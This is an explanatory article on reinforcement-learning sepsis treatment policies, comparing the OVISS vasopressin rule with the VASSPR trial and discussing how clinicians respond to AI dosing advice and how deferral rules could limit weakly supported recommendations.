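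They tested the consequences in 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes, using a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal studies. Treatment decisions came at random intervals of 10 minutes to two hours. The researchers trained three algorithms on the original data and on two-hour and four-hour windows with the corrected pairing, then tested the resulting policies on virtual patients excluded from training. Every policy trained on four-hour windows did worse than the policy that had generated the data. Some scored up to 60% lower than policies trained on the original timings.

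Retrospective evaluation did not reveal these failures. On the windowed data, it predicted results 1.5 to 3 times as good as those the policies achieved. On the original data, it was reasonably accurate for the two Q-learning algorithms. Averaging also hid dangerous glucose levels and merged separate decisions, so the reversal of cause and effect explains only part of the gap. Frost and colleagues caution that their simulated records were simpler than real ones and that the timing of decisions did not depend on the patient's condition. ICU clinicians act sooner when a patient deteriorates, so the size of the effect in sepsis could be quite different.

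Their remedy is to keep the real times of decisions and let the interval between them vary. The Q-value of a decision then moves toward

$$r+\gamma^{\Delta t}\,V(s')$$

Here Δ*t* is the time until the next decision, *r* is the discounted reward collected in the meantime, and *V(s′)* is the value of the patient's condition when that decision is due. Of the 50 healthcare studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 43 had converted their data to regular intervals and only one explicitly modelled irregular timing. How a study handles timing affects its treatment recommendations as well as their estimated value. *Insulin4RL* (2026), which provides a dataset of insulin treatment in intensive care, reports that changing the assumptions about timing can produce different policies from the same records.

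Shorter windows are a compromise, but they reduce the effective sample size. Sun and Tang compared windows of one, two, four and eight hours. The highest effective sample size among their candidate policies was more than 350 with eight-hour windows and about 80 with one-hour windows.

### Which results for severe patients need recomputing

The 2017 severity analysis should be among the first to be rechecked. In their companion paper on the same patients, Raghu and colleagues say they summarized both measurements and doses over four-hour windows, and they mention no shift between the two. This suggests that their data had the error, although only their code could confirm it. If it did, the treatment histograms and dose-gap plots for SOFA scores over 15 matched some patients with the wrong treatments and put others in the wrong severity group.

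A timing error could also help explain the mismatch in the highest SOFA regime. In the example above, the error leads to too little treatment at low blood pressure and too much at nearly normal pressure. Lu and colleagues' network similarly undertreated severe patients and overtreated mild ones. Retraining it on corrected pairs would show whether timing contributed. The effect of retraining is hard to predict at high SOFA scores, because same-window pairing also fills that regime with treated patients.

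Researchers should check how the AI Clinician's data pair measurements with treatments before relying on its estimated value or on the count of states in which clinicians had commonly given the recommended treatment. They should make the same check before relying on the finding by Festor and colleagues that clinicians gave no vasopressor and almost no fluid in 54% of cases with a mean pressure under 55. If pressure and treatment came from the same time window, patients whose pressure recovered quickly under treatment would have averaged more than 55 and been excluded from these cases. Untreated patients would have remained, so the true share who went without treatment would be lower than 54%.

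Correcting the timing will not add patients to the highest severity regime or explain why clinicians withheld a drug. It may also leave little of the benefit that earlier studies estimated. Sun and Tang used the corrected pairing on 18,377 ICU stays, with a reward that makes a policy's value equal to its estimated survival rate. One of their four-hour policies had an estimated survival rate of 94.9% (95% interval 92.5 to 96.7%). Survival under the clinicians was 94.1%, well inside that interval.

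## Vasopressin in septic shock: a learned rule and a randomized trial

A randomized trial avoids both timing errors and confounding by indication, because chance determines each patient's treatment strategy. Most learned policies have no comparable trial, but there is a related one for a 2025 rule on vasopressin in septic shock. The rule's developers found fewer deaths when care matched the rule. In October 2026, other researchers published a trial comparing earlier with later vasopressin, and mortality hardly differed between the groups. The two results are compatible, because the trial compared fixed dose thresholds rather than testing the rule, and it changed whether patients received vasopressin in only about a quarter of cases.

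Vasopressin is a hormone that narrows blood vessels by a different mechanism from norepinephrine. Guidelines suggest adding it when norepinephrine alone does not raise blood pressure enough, but they do not specify the norepinephrine dose at which to add it, and practice varies widely. In the records behind the learned rule, clinicians in one California health system typically added vasopressin when norepinephrine reached 0.14 micrograms per kilogram per minute, while those in a Pennsylvania system waited until 0.6.

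### One drug and one decision an hour

In the OVISS study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) learned the rule from data on 3,608 patients already on norepinephrine at five California hospitals. Every hour, for up to 120 hours after the onset of shock, the only decision was whether to start vasopressin. Learning to choose between two actions takes far less data than learning to choose among 25.

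The researchers then compared the rule with clinicians' decisions in 10,217 patients from 227 other US hospitals. All rows after the first show medians at the time vasopressin started.

| | Clinicians | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Norepinephrine dose (micrograms per kg per minute) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Hours since the onset of shock | 5 | 4 |
| SOFA score | 9 | 7 |
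| Lactate (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The rule would give vasopressin to almost three times as many patients as clinicians did, most of them less ill than the patients clinicians chose. The change in timing is smaller. The rule is usually described as recommending earlier vasopressin, but the median start is only an hour earlier.

The reward may help explain this. It combined survival to hospital discharge with changes in lactate, blood pressure, SOFA score and norepinephrine dose. The last three can improve soon after a patient gets vasopressin, whether or not it improves survival. Vasopressin raises blood pressure, so clinicians can turn down the norepinephrine. If that dose falls from 0.12 to 0.08, the SOFA score drops by a point, because the score counts norepinephrine but not vasopressin.

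The severity data also look incomplete. The median SOFA score at the onset of shock was 5 in the California patients and 4 in the MIMIC-IV patients, although norepinephrine by itself adds 3 or 4 points. Yet 44% of the California patients and 38% of the MIMIC-IV patients died in the hospital. In MIMIC-IV, the rule would start vasopressin in 87% of patients, at a median of five hours after onset and a median SOFA score of 10. Many measurements were probably still missing when the first score was calculated, since it is unlikely that several organs failed within hours in so many patients. Time since onset and SOFA score were among the rule's four most influential inputs, so some recommendations may depend on how complete a patient's record is.

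### How many patients received the recommended care

The rule recommended vasopressin at some point for 8,884 of the 10,217 patients. Clinicians gave it to 2,362 of these, and for 338 they started it in the hour the rule recommended. The other patients, about 6,500 or nearly three quarters of those the rule would treat, have no record of receiving vasopressin.

The records may include patients who were just as ill as these and did receive vasopressin, because prescribing habits differ so much between hospitals. The early sepsis models had a weaker basis for comparison, since their records contained almost no untreated severe patients. But the case for treating the 6,500 depends on how well the patients who did get vasopressin represent them.

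Clinicians gave vasopressin to 3,186 patients in total, including the 2,362 for whom the rule also recommended it. The other 824 were among only 1,333 patients for whom the rule never recommended the drug. Clinicians therefore treated 62% of the patients the rule would leave untreated and 27% of those it would treat. This could mean that the rule selects patients very differently from clinicians. Another, more mundane explanation is that some clinicians started the drug before the rule would have, leaving no later decision for the analysis to compare. The two explanations have very different implications for safety, and the patients' characteristics could help distinguish them.

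Kalimouttou and colleagues estimated the rule's value by weighted importance sampling, which gives the most weight to patients whose care followed the policy throughout. Based on the figures above, at most 847 patients did so. Of these, 338 started vasopressin in the recommended hour. For the other 509, the rule never recommended vasopressin and clinicians never started it, so they provide no evidence about the drug. Each of the 338 has to represent about 26 patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin.

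If those 338 had equal weights and a mortality of 40%, the standard error would be reasonably small, at under 3 percentage points. Unequal weights would make it larger, and the article doesn't report an effective sample size. The estimated difference in reward between the rule and clinicians was 31 (95% interval 15 to 52), on a scale that combines survival with the other measures and can't be converted into lives saved. In the 628 California patients set aside for testing, the difference was 15 (interval −48 to 129).

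There is much less evidence about the sickest patients. If 5% of the 338 patients had a SOFA score over 15, that would be 17 people, and a mortality rate near 50% among them would have a standard error of 12 percentage points. The article reports no significant differences in the rule's performance by sex, race or age, but it doesn't compare performance by severity, so readers can't tell from it whether the benefit extends to patients in the most severe shock.

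### What the odds ratio compares

The study's best-known result comes from a separate analysis. For every hour, Kalimouttou and colleagues noted whether clinicians had done what the rule recommended, then related this agreement to death in the hospital using a regression weighted to balance recorded differences between patients. The odds of death (the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving) were 19% lower when care agreed with the rule, an odds ratio of 0.81 (95% interval 0.73 to 0.91).

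The association between agreement and survival does not estimate vasopressin's effect, because clinicians also agree with the rule when both wait. In a made-up example of 1,000 hours in which patients have not yet had the drug, the rule recommends waiting in 500, and clinicians wait in 490 of those. It recommends starting in the other 500, and clinicians start in 20. Waiting therefore accounts for 490 of the 510 hours of agreement. If the rule tends to recommend waiting for less ill patients, agreement will be associated with survival even if vasopressin has no effect. The regression has to adjust for that difference in illness, and it can use only the information in the database.

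Kalimouttou and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the analysis in patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin, and the results were similar. However, agreement with the rule made no clear difference in patients whose clinicians had started the drug within 12 hours. This group includes more than half of the patients who got vasopressin, and the exact hour should matter most for them if early treatment saves lives. But the smaller sample may have hidden a real association.

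A simple written protocol can produce the same kind of result. *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, 2026) examined 155 patients at a hospital whose protocol was to start vasopressin once norepinephrine reached 0.25, and not before. Mortality was 30.6% when clinicians followed the protocol and 52.6% when they did not. But the published counts imply that 63 of the 98 patients treated according to protocol never needed that much norepinephrine, so their clinicians complied simply by not starting vasopressin. Of the 57 patients whose treatment departed from the protocol, 38 had reached the threshold but did not receive vasopressin.

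Departing from the protocol was still associated with higher odds of death after adjustment for SOFA score and several other factors (odds ratio 2.27, 95% interval 1.08 to 4.85). de Nadal warns that confounding by indication and time-dependent bias could explain this, and does not infer that the protocol saved lives. The same caution applies to OVISS, although its much larger sample makes chance a less likely explanation.

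### The checks for confounding

The OVISS researchers tested their result in several ways, and the outcomes are mixed:

| Analysis | Odds ratio for death (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 0.81 (0.73–0.91) |
| Hospital and ICU characteristics added, Pennsylvania patients | 0.87 (0.75–1.01) |
| Discount factor γ of 0.95 instead of 0.99 | 0.91 (0.79–1.11) |
| Two-hour windows | Not significant |
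| All parts of the reward weighted equally | Not significant |
| Agreement with a rule to start vasopressin two hours after onset | 1.10 (0.94–1.30) |

Adding the hospital characteristics hardly changed the estimate, which is mildly reassuring. The two-hour windows and equal weights are more worrying, because the apparent benefit depends on such choices, as it did for earlier sepsis policies.

The last row was a falsification test, which should show no association if the method works. Kalimouttou and colleagues expected a blanket two-hour rule to have no effect on mortality, and the result is consistent with that. But two hours is earlier than the learned rule's median of four. If early vasopressin saved many lives, agreement with the two-hour rule might also look beneficial. The result therefore supports the method but somewhat weakens the idea that earlier is better.

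A second falsification test used as its outcome whether a death fell in an odd or an even hour, which no treatment should affect. It too showed no significant association (1.17, 0.94 to 1.44). Such a test can expose some errors in the analysis, but not confounding by indication. Sicker patients are more likely to die, but not more likely to die in an odd hour than an even one, so a badly confounded analysis could still pass.

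The researchers also calculated an E-value, which is how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain the whole association. For a protective risk ratio *RR*, it is

$$E=\frac{1}{RR}+\sqrt{\frac{1}{RR}\left(\frac{1}{RR}-1\right)}$$

Because death was common, the square root of the odds ratio approximates the risk ratio. The square root of 0.81 is 0.90, which gives the published E-value of 1.46. An unrecorded factor could explain the result if it multiplied the risk of death by 1.46 and was just as strongly related to departures from the rule. For the upper end of the interval, 0.91, the same formula gives 1.27, so a weaker factor could make the result non-significant.

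An unmeasured factor could easily be this strong in intensive care. The database did not record the source of the infection or how soon doctors controlled it. Decisions to limit life-prolonging treatment could matter even more. If such a decision makes death 2.5 times as likely, it could explain the association even if it were only 1.2 times as common among patients whose care departed from the rule as among those whose care followed it. Clinicians who have agreed not to escalate treatment would have good reason not to add a second vasopressor.

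The odds of needing kidney replacement therapy were 53% lower when treatment agreed with the learned rule, but the interval for the odds ratio, 0.46 to 0.49, is implausibly narrow. That precision would require roughly 15,000 events, and fewer than 1,500 of the patients began this therapy after the onset of shock. The calculation may have counted some patients many times. The width of the interval for death is plausible, given that about 4,100 patients died.

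Kalimouttou and colleagues acknowledge that confounding may have obscured the true effects, and they call for randomized trials before the rule is used at the bedside. They also note that the rule does not cover the dose of vasopressin or when to stop it.

### Thirteen hospitals that switched strategy every month

Earlier randomized trials give limited support to using vasopressin in less severe shock. They had not shown that it significantly reduced mortality, according to The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a critical appraisal of the study. NEJM Clinician describes VASST, the largest trial the appraisal names, which compared low-dose vasopressin with more norepinephrine in 778 patients whom the researchers had grouped beforehand by severity of shock. Patients with milder shock seemed to do better on vasopressin, but the test for a difference between the two severity groups gave a *P* value of 0.10,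 so chance remains a reasonable explanation.

None of this settled when to add vasopressin. In *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic*, Peltan, Groat and colleagues (2025) planned a trial, VASSPR, to compare two thresholds. Nurses would start vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reached the equivalent of either 0.1 or 0.4 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute, depending on the strategy.

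Each of 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho alternated monthly between the two strategies until the trial ended, starting with one chosen at random. Every adult who started a vasopressor for septic shock entered the trial and stayed in the group assigned to the month when treatment began. The hospitals built the current threshold into their standard electronic orders, with pop-up reminders, but clinicians could start vasopressin at a different threshold or not use it.

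Alternating by month compares each hospital with itself, so differences in habits or patients between hospitals largely cancel out. It also avoids the delay of asking each patient for consent, which matters when treatment has to start within minutes. The main weakness is that clinicians knew the assigned strategy and could disregard it, which makes the two groups more alike.

Peltan and colleagues published the results in *JAMA* in October 2026. HealthDay (2026) reports that among patients whose treatment was likely to depend on the strategy, 68.0% received vasopressin in lower-threshold months and 42.7% in higher-threshold months. Among those who received it, the median peak dose of other vasopressors beforehand was 0.14 and 0.34, respectively. Among all 3,959 patients, 28-day mortality was 31.8% under the lower threshold and 33.0% under the higher one.

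If the two groups were about the same size, the difference of 1.2 points has a rough 95% interval from about 4 fewer deaths per 100 patients with the lower threshold to about 2 more. Grouping by hospital and month, which this calculation ignores, could widen the interval slightly, but a large benefit from the lower threshold is still unlikely. The trial included almost twice the roughly 2,050 patients Peltan and colleagues had planned for, and the 5.4-point difference they had planned for falls outside the interval.

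In Infosalus' *Sepsis*, a Spanish news report on the trial, Peltan interprets the results to mean that doctors can safely wait to see whether a patient gets worse. On average that seems reasonable, especially as vasopressin is expensive and cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too little blood, was slightly more common with early use. But "safely" is a little strong if waiting could still lead to 3 or 4 more deaths per 100 patients.

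The median number of days without kidney replacement therapy was 29 under both strategies. This is weak evidence about the kidney benefit in OVISS. If most patients never need the therapy, the median stays at its maximum even if one strategy halves the number who need it.

### Can the trial and the learned rule both be right?

The trial came close to testing the rule in one respect, the norepinephrine dose at which vasopressin is started. The median dose before vasopressin was 0.34 with the higher threshold and 0.14 with the lower one. Following the rule instead of clinicians' practice would reduce the dose at the start from 0.37 to 0.20. If adding vasopressin at lower norepinephrine doses were enough to produce a benefit as large as the OVISS odds ratio suggests, the trial should have had some chance of detecting it.

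How much of a chance depends on how many patients were treated differently. Start with the mortality of 33.0% under the higher threshold and apply the odds ratio from OVISS:

$$\frac{0.33}{0.67}\times 0.81\approx 0.399,\qquad \frac{0.399}{1.399}\approx 28.5\%$$

This would be a reduction of 4.5 points, just outside the rough interval for the trial. But the lower threshold raised the share of patients who got vasopressin by only about 25 points. If only those extra patients benefited, the expected reduction across the whole group would be

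$$4.5\times 0.253\approx 1.1\ \text{points}$$

The observed difference was 1.2 points. This match does not confirm the rule, because the rough interval also includes zero and a small harm. A trial would need about 57,000 patients, more than 14 times as many as Peltan and colleagues enrolled, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1.1 points.

The calculation is also crude. It treats the odds ratio of 0.81, which describes hour-by-hour agreement, as the effect of getting vasopressin at all. The expected reduction of 1.1 is too low because it ignores any benefit to patients who would have received the drug under either strategy but got it sooner under the lower threshold. But the 25-point gap applies only to patients whose treatment was likely to differ. Peltan and colleagues had expected about 70% of patients to need at least 0.1 of norepinephrine. If the gap applies to that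 70%, it shrinks to about 18 points across the whole trial, and the expected reduction falls to 0.8.

Another version assumes that 4.5 points is the benefit of replacing ordinary practice with the rule, which would raise vasopressin use from 31% to 87%. The trial achieved less than half of that 56-point increase, so the expected reduction would be about 2 points. All three figures fit within the trial's interval. The trial can neither confirm nor exclude the benefit claimed for the rule.

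Defenders of the rule also argue that it selects the right patients and the right hour, while a threshold depends only on the norepinephrine dose. Romain Pirracchio, OVISS's senior author, stresses in HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* that no single rule fits every patient. In principle, vasopressin could help some patients and harm others. A trial of a threshold could then find no average effect, even if a rule that separated the two groups would save lives.

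But the learned rule does little such selection, because it recommends the drug for 87% of patients. If giving early vasopressin to everyone had no effect on average mortality, the drug could lower mortality by 5 percentage points in that 87% only by raising it about 33 points in the other 13%. Harm that large would probably have been noticed. The rule could still help by choosing a better hour for each patient, but a large gain is doubtful because its timing differs from clinicians' by a median of only one hour.

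The trial therefore weakens the case for the rule but does not settle the question. Before October 2026, the claim that giving vasopressin earlier and to more patients saves lives rested mainly on adjusted analyses of patient records and on a subgroup of an older trial that hinted at a benefit. A randomized comparison now suggests that the average benefit of starting earlier is small or absent, and the OVISS result already depended on the length of the time windows and the weights in the reward. An effect of 4 or 5 points from following the rule now looks less likely, though a smaller one is still quite possible.

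The two studies provide less evidence about the sickest patients. A patient whose norepinephrine rises from 0.1 to 0.4 within an hour would get vasopressin at almost the same time under either threshold. The strategies differ most for patients whose dose settles between the two thresholds, who get the drug under only one strategy. The trial is therefore mainly informative about moderate shock.

Peltan and colleagues planned to examine whether the effect varied with seven characteristics, including the SOFA score without its circulation points, which vasopressors raise. But if 5% of the trial's patients were in the most severe group, only about 100 of them would be assigned to each strategy. With mortality near 60%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in mortality between strategies would extend about 14 percentage points in either direction.

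### A trial of the rule itself

To find out whether the learned rule saves lives, researchers would have to randomize patients or hospitals to care with or without its advice. Any benefit over usual care might come simply from giving more vasopressin sooner, rather than from what the rule learned, so a third group should follow a fixed threshold, such as 0.2, close to the dose at which the rule typically starts the drug. If the rule and the threshold did equally well, hospitals could use the threshold, which is easier to check and needs no software.

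A trial is most efficient if it randomizes each patient when the rule first recommends vasopressin and the patient is not yet receiving it, because the advice could then change treatment for everyone enrolled. But a clinician who sees the advice for one patient may treat the next one differently, even if that patient is in the comparison group. Alternating whole hospitals by month, as in VASSPR, reduces this problem but includes many patients whose treatment the advice would not change.

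The number of patients a trial would need depends on how often clinicians follow the rule's advice. If the advice lowered mortality from 33.0% to 28.5%, a trial comparing the rule with usual care would need about 3,300 patients for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If clinicians ignored so much of the advice that only half of this benefit remained, the trial would need about 13,400. Detecting a difference between the rule and a fixed threshold would probably take even more patients.

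Severe patients would need their own enrollment target, because detecting a fall in their mortality from 60% to 50% takes about 770 of them. If they make up 4% of those enrolled, the whole trial would need more than 19,000 patients. Researchers could instead enroll extra severe patients from large referral hospitals, or accept in advance that the trial will not answer the question for this group. In any case, they should define the group by how sick patients were before randomization and report its deaths separately to the safety monitoring committee during the trial.

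The rule must also stay fixed throughout, including its time windows and how it handles missing measurements, because, judging from the records, small changes to these can alter the result. The researchers would need to count not only deaths but also irregular heart rhythms, cardiogenic shock and loss of blood flow to the fingers or gut, since the rule would expose many more people to the drug's risks.

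No such trial appears to have begun. HospiMedica reports that the OVISS researchers plan to introduce the model in clinical settings and then expand nationally through a clinical AI platform, but it mentions no randomized comparison. Introducing the model one hospital at a time, in random order, would provide that comparison at little extra cost.

The closest study under way is a pilot at the Cleveland Clinic that plans to enroll 300 patients. According to FindATrial's *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock*, software in the electronic health record randomizes patients to early or standard vasopressin, with the timing based on their norepinephrine dose. The pilot does not use the learned rule, and its main aim is to check whether the software can produce two groups that start vasopressin at clearly different norepinephrine doses. This is worth establishing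 before anyone plans a trial of a more complicated rule, because many clinicians in VASSPR did not follow the assigned threshold.

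## Decision support, deferral or no use at the bedside

Where no trial exists, developers usually offer another safeguard, in which the policy only recommends treatment and a clinician decides. This protects patients if clinicians notice and reject bad recommendations. In experiments, intensive care doctors rejected most of the extremely wrong advice, but they had time to think, and seeing the advice often changed the doses they chose themselves. With a patient who has a SOFA score of 17 and falling blood pressure, a doctor has much less time, and the records contain few similar patients. Outside a trial, it is safer for the policy to give no advice for such a patient.

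### How far advice moves a dose

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) studied how advice from the AI Clinician affects prescriptions. The researchers showed 86 ICU doctors patient data on a computer and asked which doses of fluid and vasopressor they would give over the next hour. Each doctor saw 16 cases, the first four for practice. The cases came with either no further information, the doses that clinicians had given to similar patients in MIMIC-III, or the AI Clinician's doses, with or without an explanation. Different doctors saw the same patient with different information, so the researchers could compare their prescriptions.

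| Information added | Average shift in fluid (mL per hour) | Average shift in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other clinicians' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI Clinician's doses | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI Clinician's doses with an explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The shifts were statistically significant with the AI Clinician's advice but not with other clinicians' doses. Part of each figure probably reflects ordinary disagreement between doctors, because the researchers counted a difference in either direction as a shift. The experiment shows that advice influences doctors, but it can't show whether their decisions improve, because the cases had no agreed correct dose.

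The explanation listed the five measurements in which the patient was closest to the average for his state. It did not make the advice more influential, and doctors who rated explanations as useful did not follow the advice more closely. A doctor can learn from such an explanation that the patient's heart rate is typical of his state without learning that only five patients in that state received the recommended dose, which is what she most needs to know when a recommendation is weakly supported. The advice included no range or other sign of uncertainty, so it is unknown whether doctors would have discounted a poorly supported dose if they had been shown the uncertainty.

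Doctors' prescriptions became more alike when the advice was lower than their usual doses and more varied when it was higher. This matters because several learned policies recommend too little treatment for the sickest patients. If three doctors agree on a low dose after seeing the same low recommendation, their agreement is not an independent check of the advice.

### Unsafe advice in a simulated ICU

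In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), Festor, Nagendran and others in the same group then tested how doctors respond to unsafe advice. They put 38 ICU doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis, prescribed both drugs, saw a recommendation and prescribed again. The doctors also said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

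The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves. Of the six recommendations for each doctor, four were safe and two were unsafe because the dose of one or both drugs was far too high or far too low. The companion article *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* reports that other doctors agreed with these labels 93% of the time in a pilot test.

The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (95% interval 75 to 91%) and 29% of the safe ones. The 92% figure for unsafe advice in the article's summary also counts cases where doctors did not stop the recommendation but asked for a senior opinion. Of 76 unsafe recommendations, doctors stopped about 63, referred 7 more to a senior colleague, and did neither for 6.

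Doctors who stop a recommendation can still be influenced by it. The doctors changed their own prescriptions in 46% of all cases. They moved their vasopressor doses by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. But the unsafe doses were further from what the doctors had first chosen, and as a share of that distance, the doctors moved about as much after unsafe advice as after safe advice. Those most influenced by unsafe advice tended to ask for senior help, which is a good safeguard when a senior colleague is nearby.

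The 19 doctors whose eye-tracking glasses worked looked at the AI screen 37% more often when the advice was unsafe, but they paid no more attention to the explanations and did not look again at the patient's chart or monitor. They seem to have recognized bad advice mainly by comparing it with the dose they already had in mind. That works when the advice is extreme, but less well when the doctor is unsure of the dose, as she may well be with an unusually sick patient.

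After one of the unsafe recommendations, the nurse tried three times to change the doctor's mind. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, gave in and accepted the recommendation they had meant to reject.

The researchers acknowledge that such extreme doses may have made the advice easier to reject than it would be in practice. They also put no time pressure on the doctors, who had about seven minutes per patient. The 83% figure is therefore probably too high for subtle errors in an emergency.

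### When doctors improve on poor advice

A more recent experiment gives a better reason for confidence in clinicians. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US critical care physicians written cases based on complex patients in MIMIC-IV. Five specialists had rated every possible treatment beforehand, without seeing the AI advice.

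The advice came from a system that finds the 100 most similar time windows in the records, calculates the death rate among them for each of 12 treatments, and recommends the treatment with the lowest rate. That leaves an average of about eight windows per treatment, so a treatment can easily have the lowest rate by chance.

| What physicians saw | Chose a top-rated treatment | Would have done so by always following the advice |
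|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than they would have by always following it. When the recommendation was poor, they often chose a similar treatment instead, for example by accepting the advice on fluid but changing the vasopressor. A few wrote that the advice made them think harder about the patient.

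The advantage over physicians without advice could still be due to chance (*P* = 0.077). With advice, physicians chose the exact treatment the system recommended 27% of the time, compared with 8% without it, and this increase was not clearly smaller when the advice was poor. When the system listed a good treatment among the options to avoid, the share of physicians choosing a treatment on that list fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. Methods that flag treatments to avoid, like the one by Fatemi and colleagues, could therefore steer doctors away from the right treatment if a flag is wrong.

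Before the experiment, Sivaraman and colleagues estimated the system's value in 6,928 other patients. It seemed to do better than clinicians overall, but significantly less well in patients with abnormal results in at least five of eight categories, such as kidney function and clotting. It did not do significantly worse in patients with SOFA scores of 10 or more, though this is not very reassuring for a patient who scores 17. That score requires points in at least five of the six organ systems, so he would very probably belong to the group with many abnormal results.

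### Three positions, tested on one patient

In a hypothetical case, a man with a SOFA score of 17 is on a ventilator and receiving norepinephrine at 0.3 micrograms per kilogram per minute. His mean arterial pressure falls from 66 to 54 mmHg in 15 minutes. A policy recommends leaving the norepinephrine unchanged and giving a liter of fluid. Six comparable patients in the records received this treatment, and four survived. The advice is plausible, but the fluid could worsen his breathing, and he may need more norepinephrine immediately.

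One position is that the system should advise on every patient and show how uncertain its advice is. The doctor has to act, and evidence from six patients may be better than none. Doctors are trained to weigh imperfect evidence, and withholding it assumes that they can't. The experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues supports this view, since physicians turned poor advice into better decisions.

For this man, however, the display would show an estimated survival of 67%, with a 95% interval from about 30% to 90%. The doctor can learn almost nothing from this about whether fluid is better than more norepinephrine, and the interval doesn't account for confounding. Physicians in the written cases took a median of 106 seconds per decision, with nothing else to attend to. At the bedside, she may spend that time reading an estimate that should not change her mind, and the recommended dose may influence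 her anyway. Showing uncertainty makes more sense for a stable patient, when she has time to consider it.

Supporters of deferral want the software to give advice only where the records support it. Software can count comparable patients instantly, which a doctor in an emergency cannot do. Deferral also lets hospitals use a policy for the many patients it may suit without waiting until it works for everyone. The 2017 warning against using a sepsis model for patients with SOFA scores over 15 was a simple form of deferral.

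The system would give no recommendation for the man with the falling pressure, and his doctor would treat him as she would have without it. One objection is that deferral withholds help in complex cases, where guidelines are least useful and clinicians most want it, though their wanting help does not make the advice reliable. A more serious objection is that deferral protects against sparse data but not against confounding by indication.

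That objection leads to the strictest position, giving no advice until a randomized trial has shown a benefit. Hospitals expect such a trial for a new drug, and a policy that changes drug doses can do as much harm. Good results on old records are a poor substitute for a trial. The simulation study cites an alert for acute kidney injury that performed well on such records but worsened outcomes when hospitals used it. The doctors in Nagendran and colleagues' experiment also rated randomized evidence as more important than observational evidence for their own use of such a system.

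Under this rule, the man gets usual care unless he is in a trial. The drawback is that a trial may never include enough patients like him, so a policy that could help them might stay unused. Usual care is not reliably good, since unaided physicians chose a top-rated treatment in fewer than half of the complex cases. Still, there is no evidence that a learned policy would do better for patients with scores over 15, and several policies have recommended clearly inadequate treatment for them.

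Deferral and trials solve different problems, so it makes sense to use both. Researchers can first run the software without showing its advice to anyone. They can then randomize patients to care with or without the advice, with deferral built in. If patients benefit, hospitals can use the software for the kinds of patients the trial covered. Under this approach, clinicians would probably get no advice for patients with a SOFA score of 17 for years.

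### A deferral rule, step by step

The limits below are illustrative, and researchers would have to choose their own before seeing any results.

The software first counts comparable patients. It should count people, not time windows, and only those within a fixed distance of the current patient. It should require a minimum number for both the recommended treatment and the usual one. If *n* patients received each treatment and about half died, the 95% interval for the difference in mortality extends this far in either direction:

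$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5}{n}}$$

With 50 patients per treatment, that is 20 percentage points, and with 200 it is 10. A minimum of 50 patients therefore protects only against large errors due to chance.

Next, the software compares the recommendations of, say, 20 models trained with different patient samples, random seeds and time windows. At least 18 must recommend the same treatment or a neighboring dose. Sivaraman and colleagues' system did significantly worse where the plausible treatments differed widely, which is a reason to treat disagreement as a warning.

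The software then checks the patient's current measurements against fixed safety rules, such as rules covering the four hazard scenarios used to test the AI Clinician. It also checks that those measurements are still close to the ones the policy used. If blood pressure has changed by more than 10 mm Hg, the recommendation is out of date.

| Check | Limit | SOFA score 8, pressure steady at 63 | SOFA score 17, pressure falling to 54 |
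|---|---|---|---|
| Comparable patients who got the recommended treatment | At least 50 | 140 | 6 |
| Comparable patients who got the usual treatment | At least 50 | 310 | 190 |
| Models that agree | At least 18 of 20 | 19 | 19 |
| Change in pressure since the policy's data | At most 10 mm Hg | 1 | 12 |
| Safety rules broken | None | None | None |
| Result | | Advice | No recommendation |

For the sicker patient, the models recommend the same treatment and it breaks no safety rule, but only six people received it. A system that relied on agreement between models would have recommended it.

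The software should run every check even after one has failed. A shortage of comparable patients is a limit of the data, but a broken safety rule means the policy itself has a fault that someone should investigate.

When the system defers, it should display a short message such as "No recommendation: too few similar patients", because a doctor who is used to prompts could take a blank screen to mean that nothing needs doing. For less urgent decisions, the system could instead show what clinicians did in similar cases. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* describes such a display, which leaves out patients' outcomes and indicates when clinicians were inconsistent. This display would be of little use if the "similar" patients were much less ill than the patient being treated.

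Doctors may learn nothing new from much of the advice that passes even a well-designed deferral rule. Policies kept close to clinicians' practice have the same limit.

### Where to set the minimum

Setting the minimum too low lets through recommendations based on chance, but setting it too high discards useful advice, and doctors may stop looking at a system that rarely gives any. The following example uses made-up effects for 10,000 patients whose doctors disagree with the policy and follow its advice half the time.

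| Comparable patients | Number of patients | Effect of following the advice on the risk of death | Change in deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 2,000 | 3 points higher | 30 more |
| 30 to 99 | 3,000 | 0.4 points lower | 6 fewer |
| 100 to 299 | 4,000 | 1 point lower | 20 fewer |
| 300 or more | 1,000 | 1 point lower | 5 fewer |

With no minimum level of support, the system prevents one death overall. With a minimum of 30 it prevents 31, with 100 it prevents 25, and with 300 only 5. The total with no minimum is low because it includes 30 extra deaths among patients with the least support, many of whom would be the sickest.

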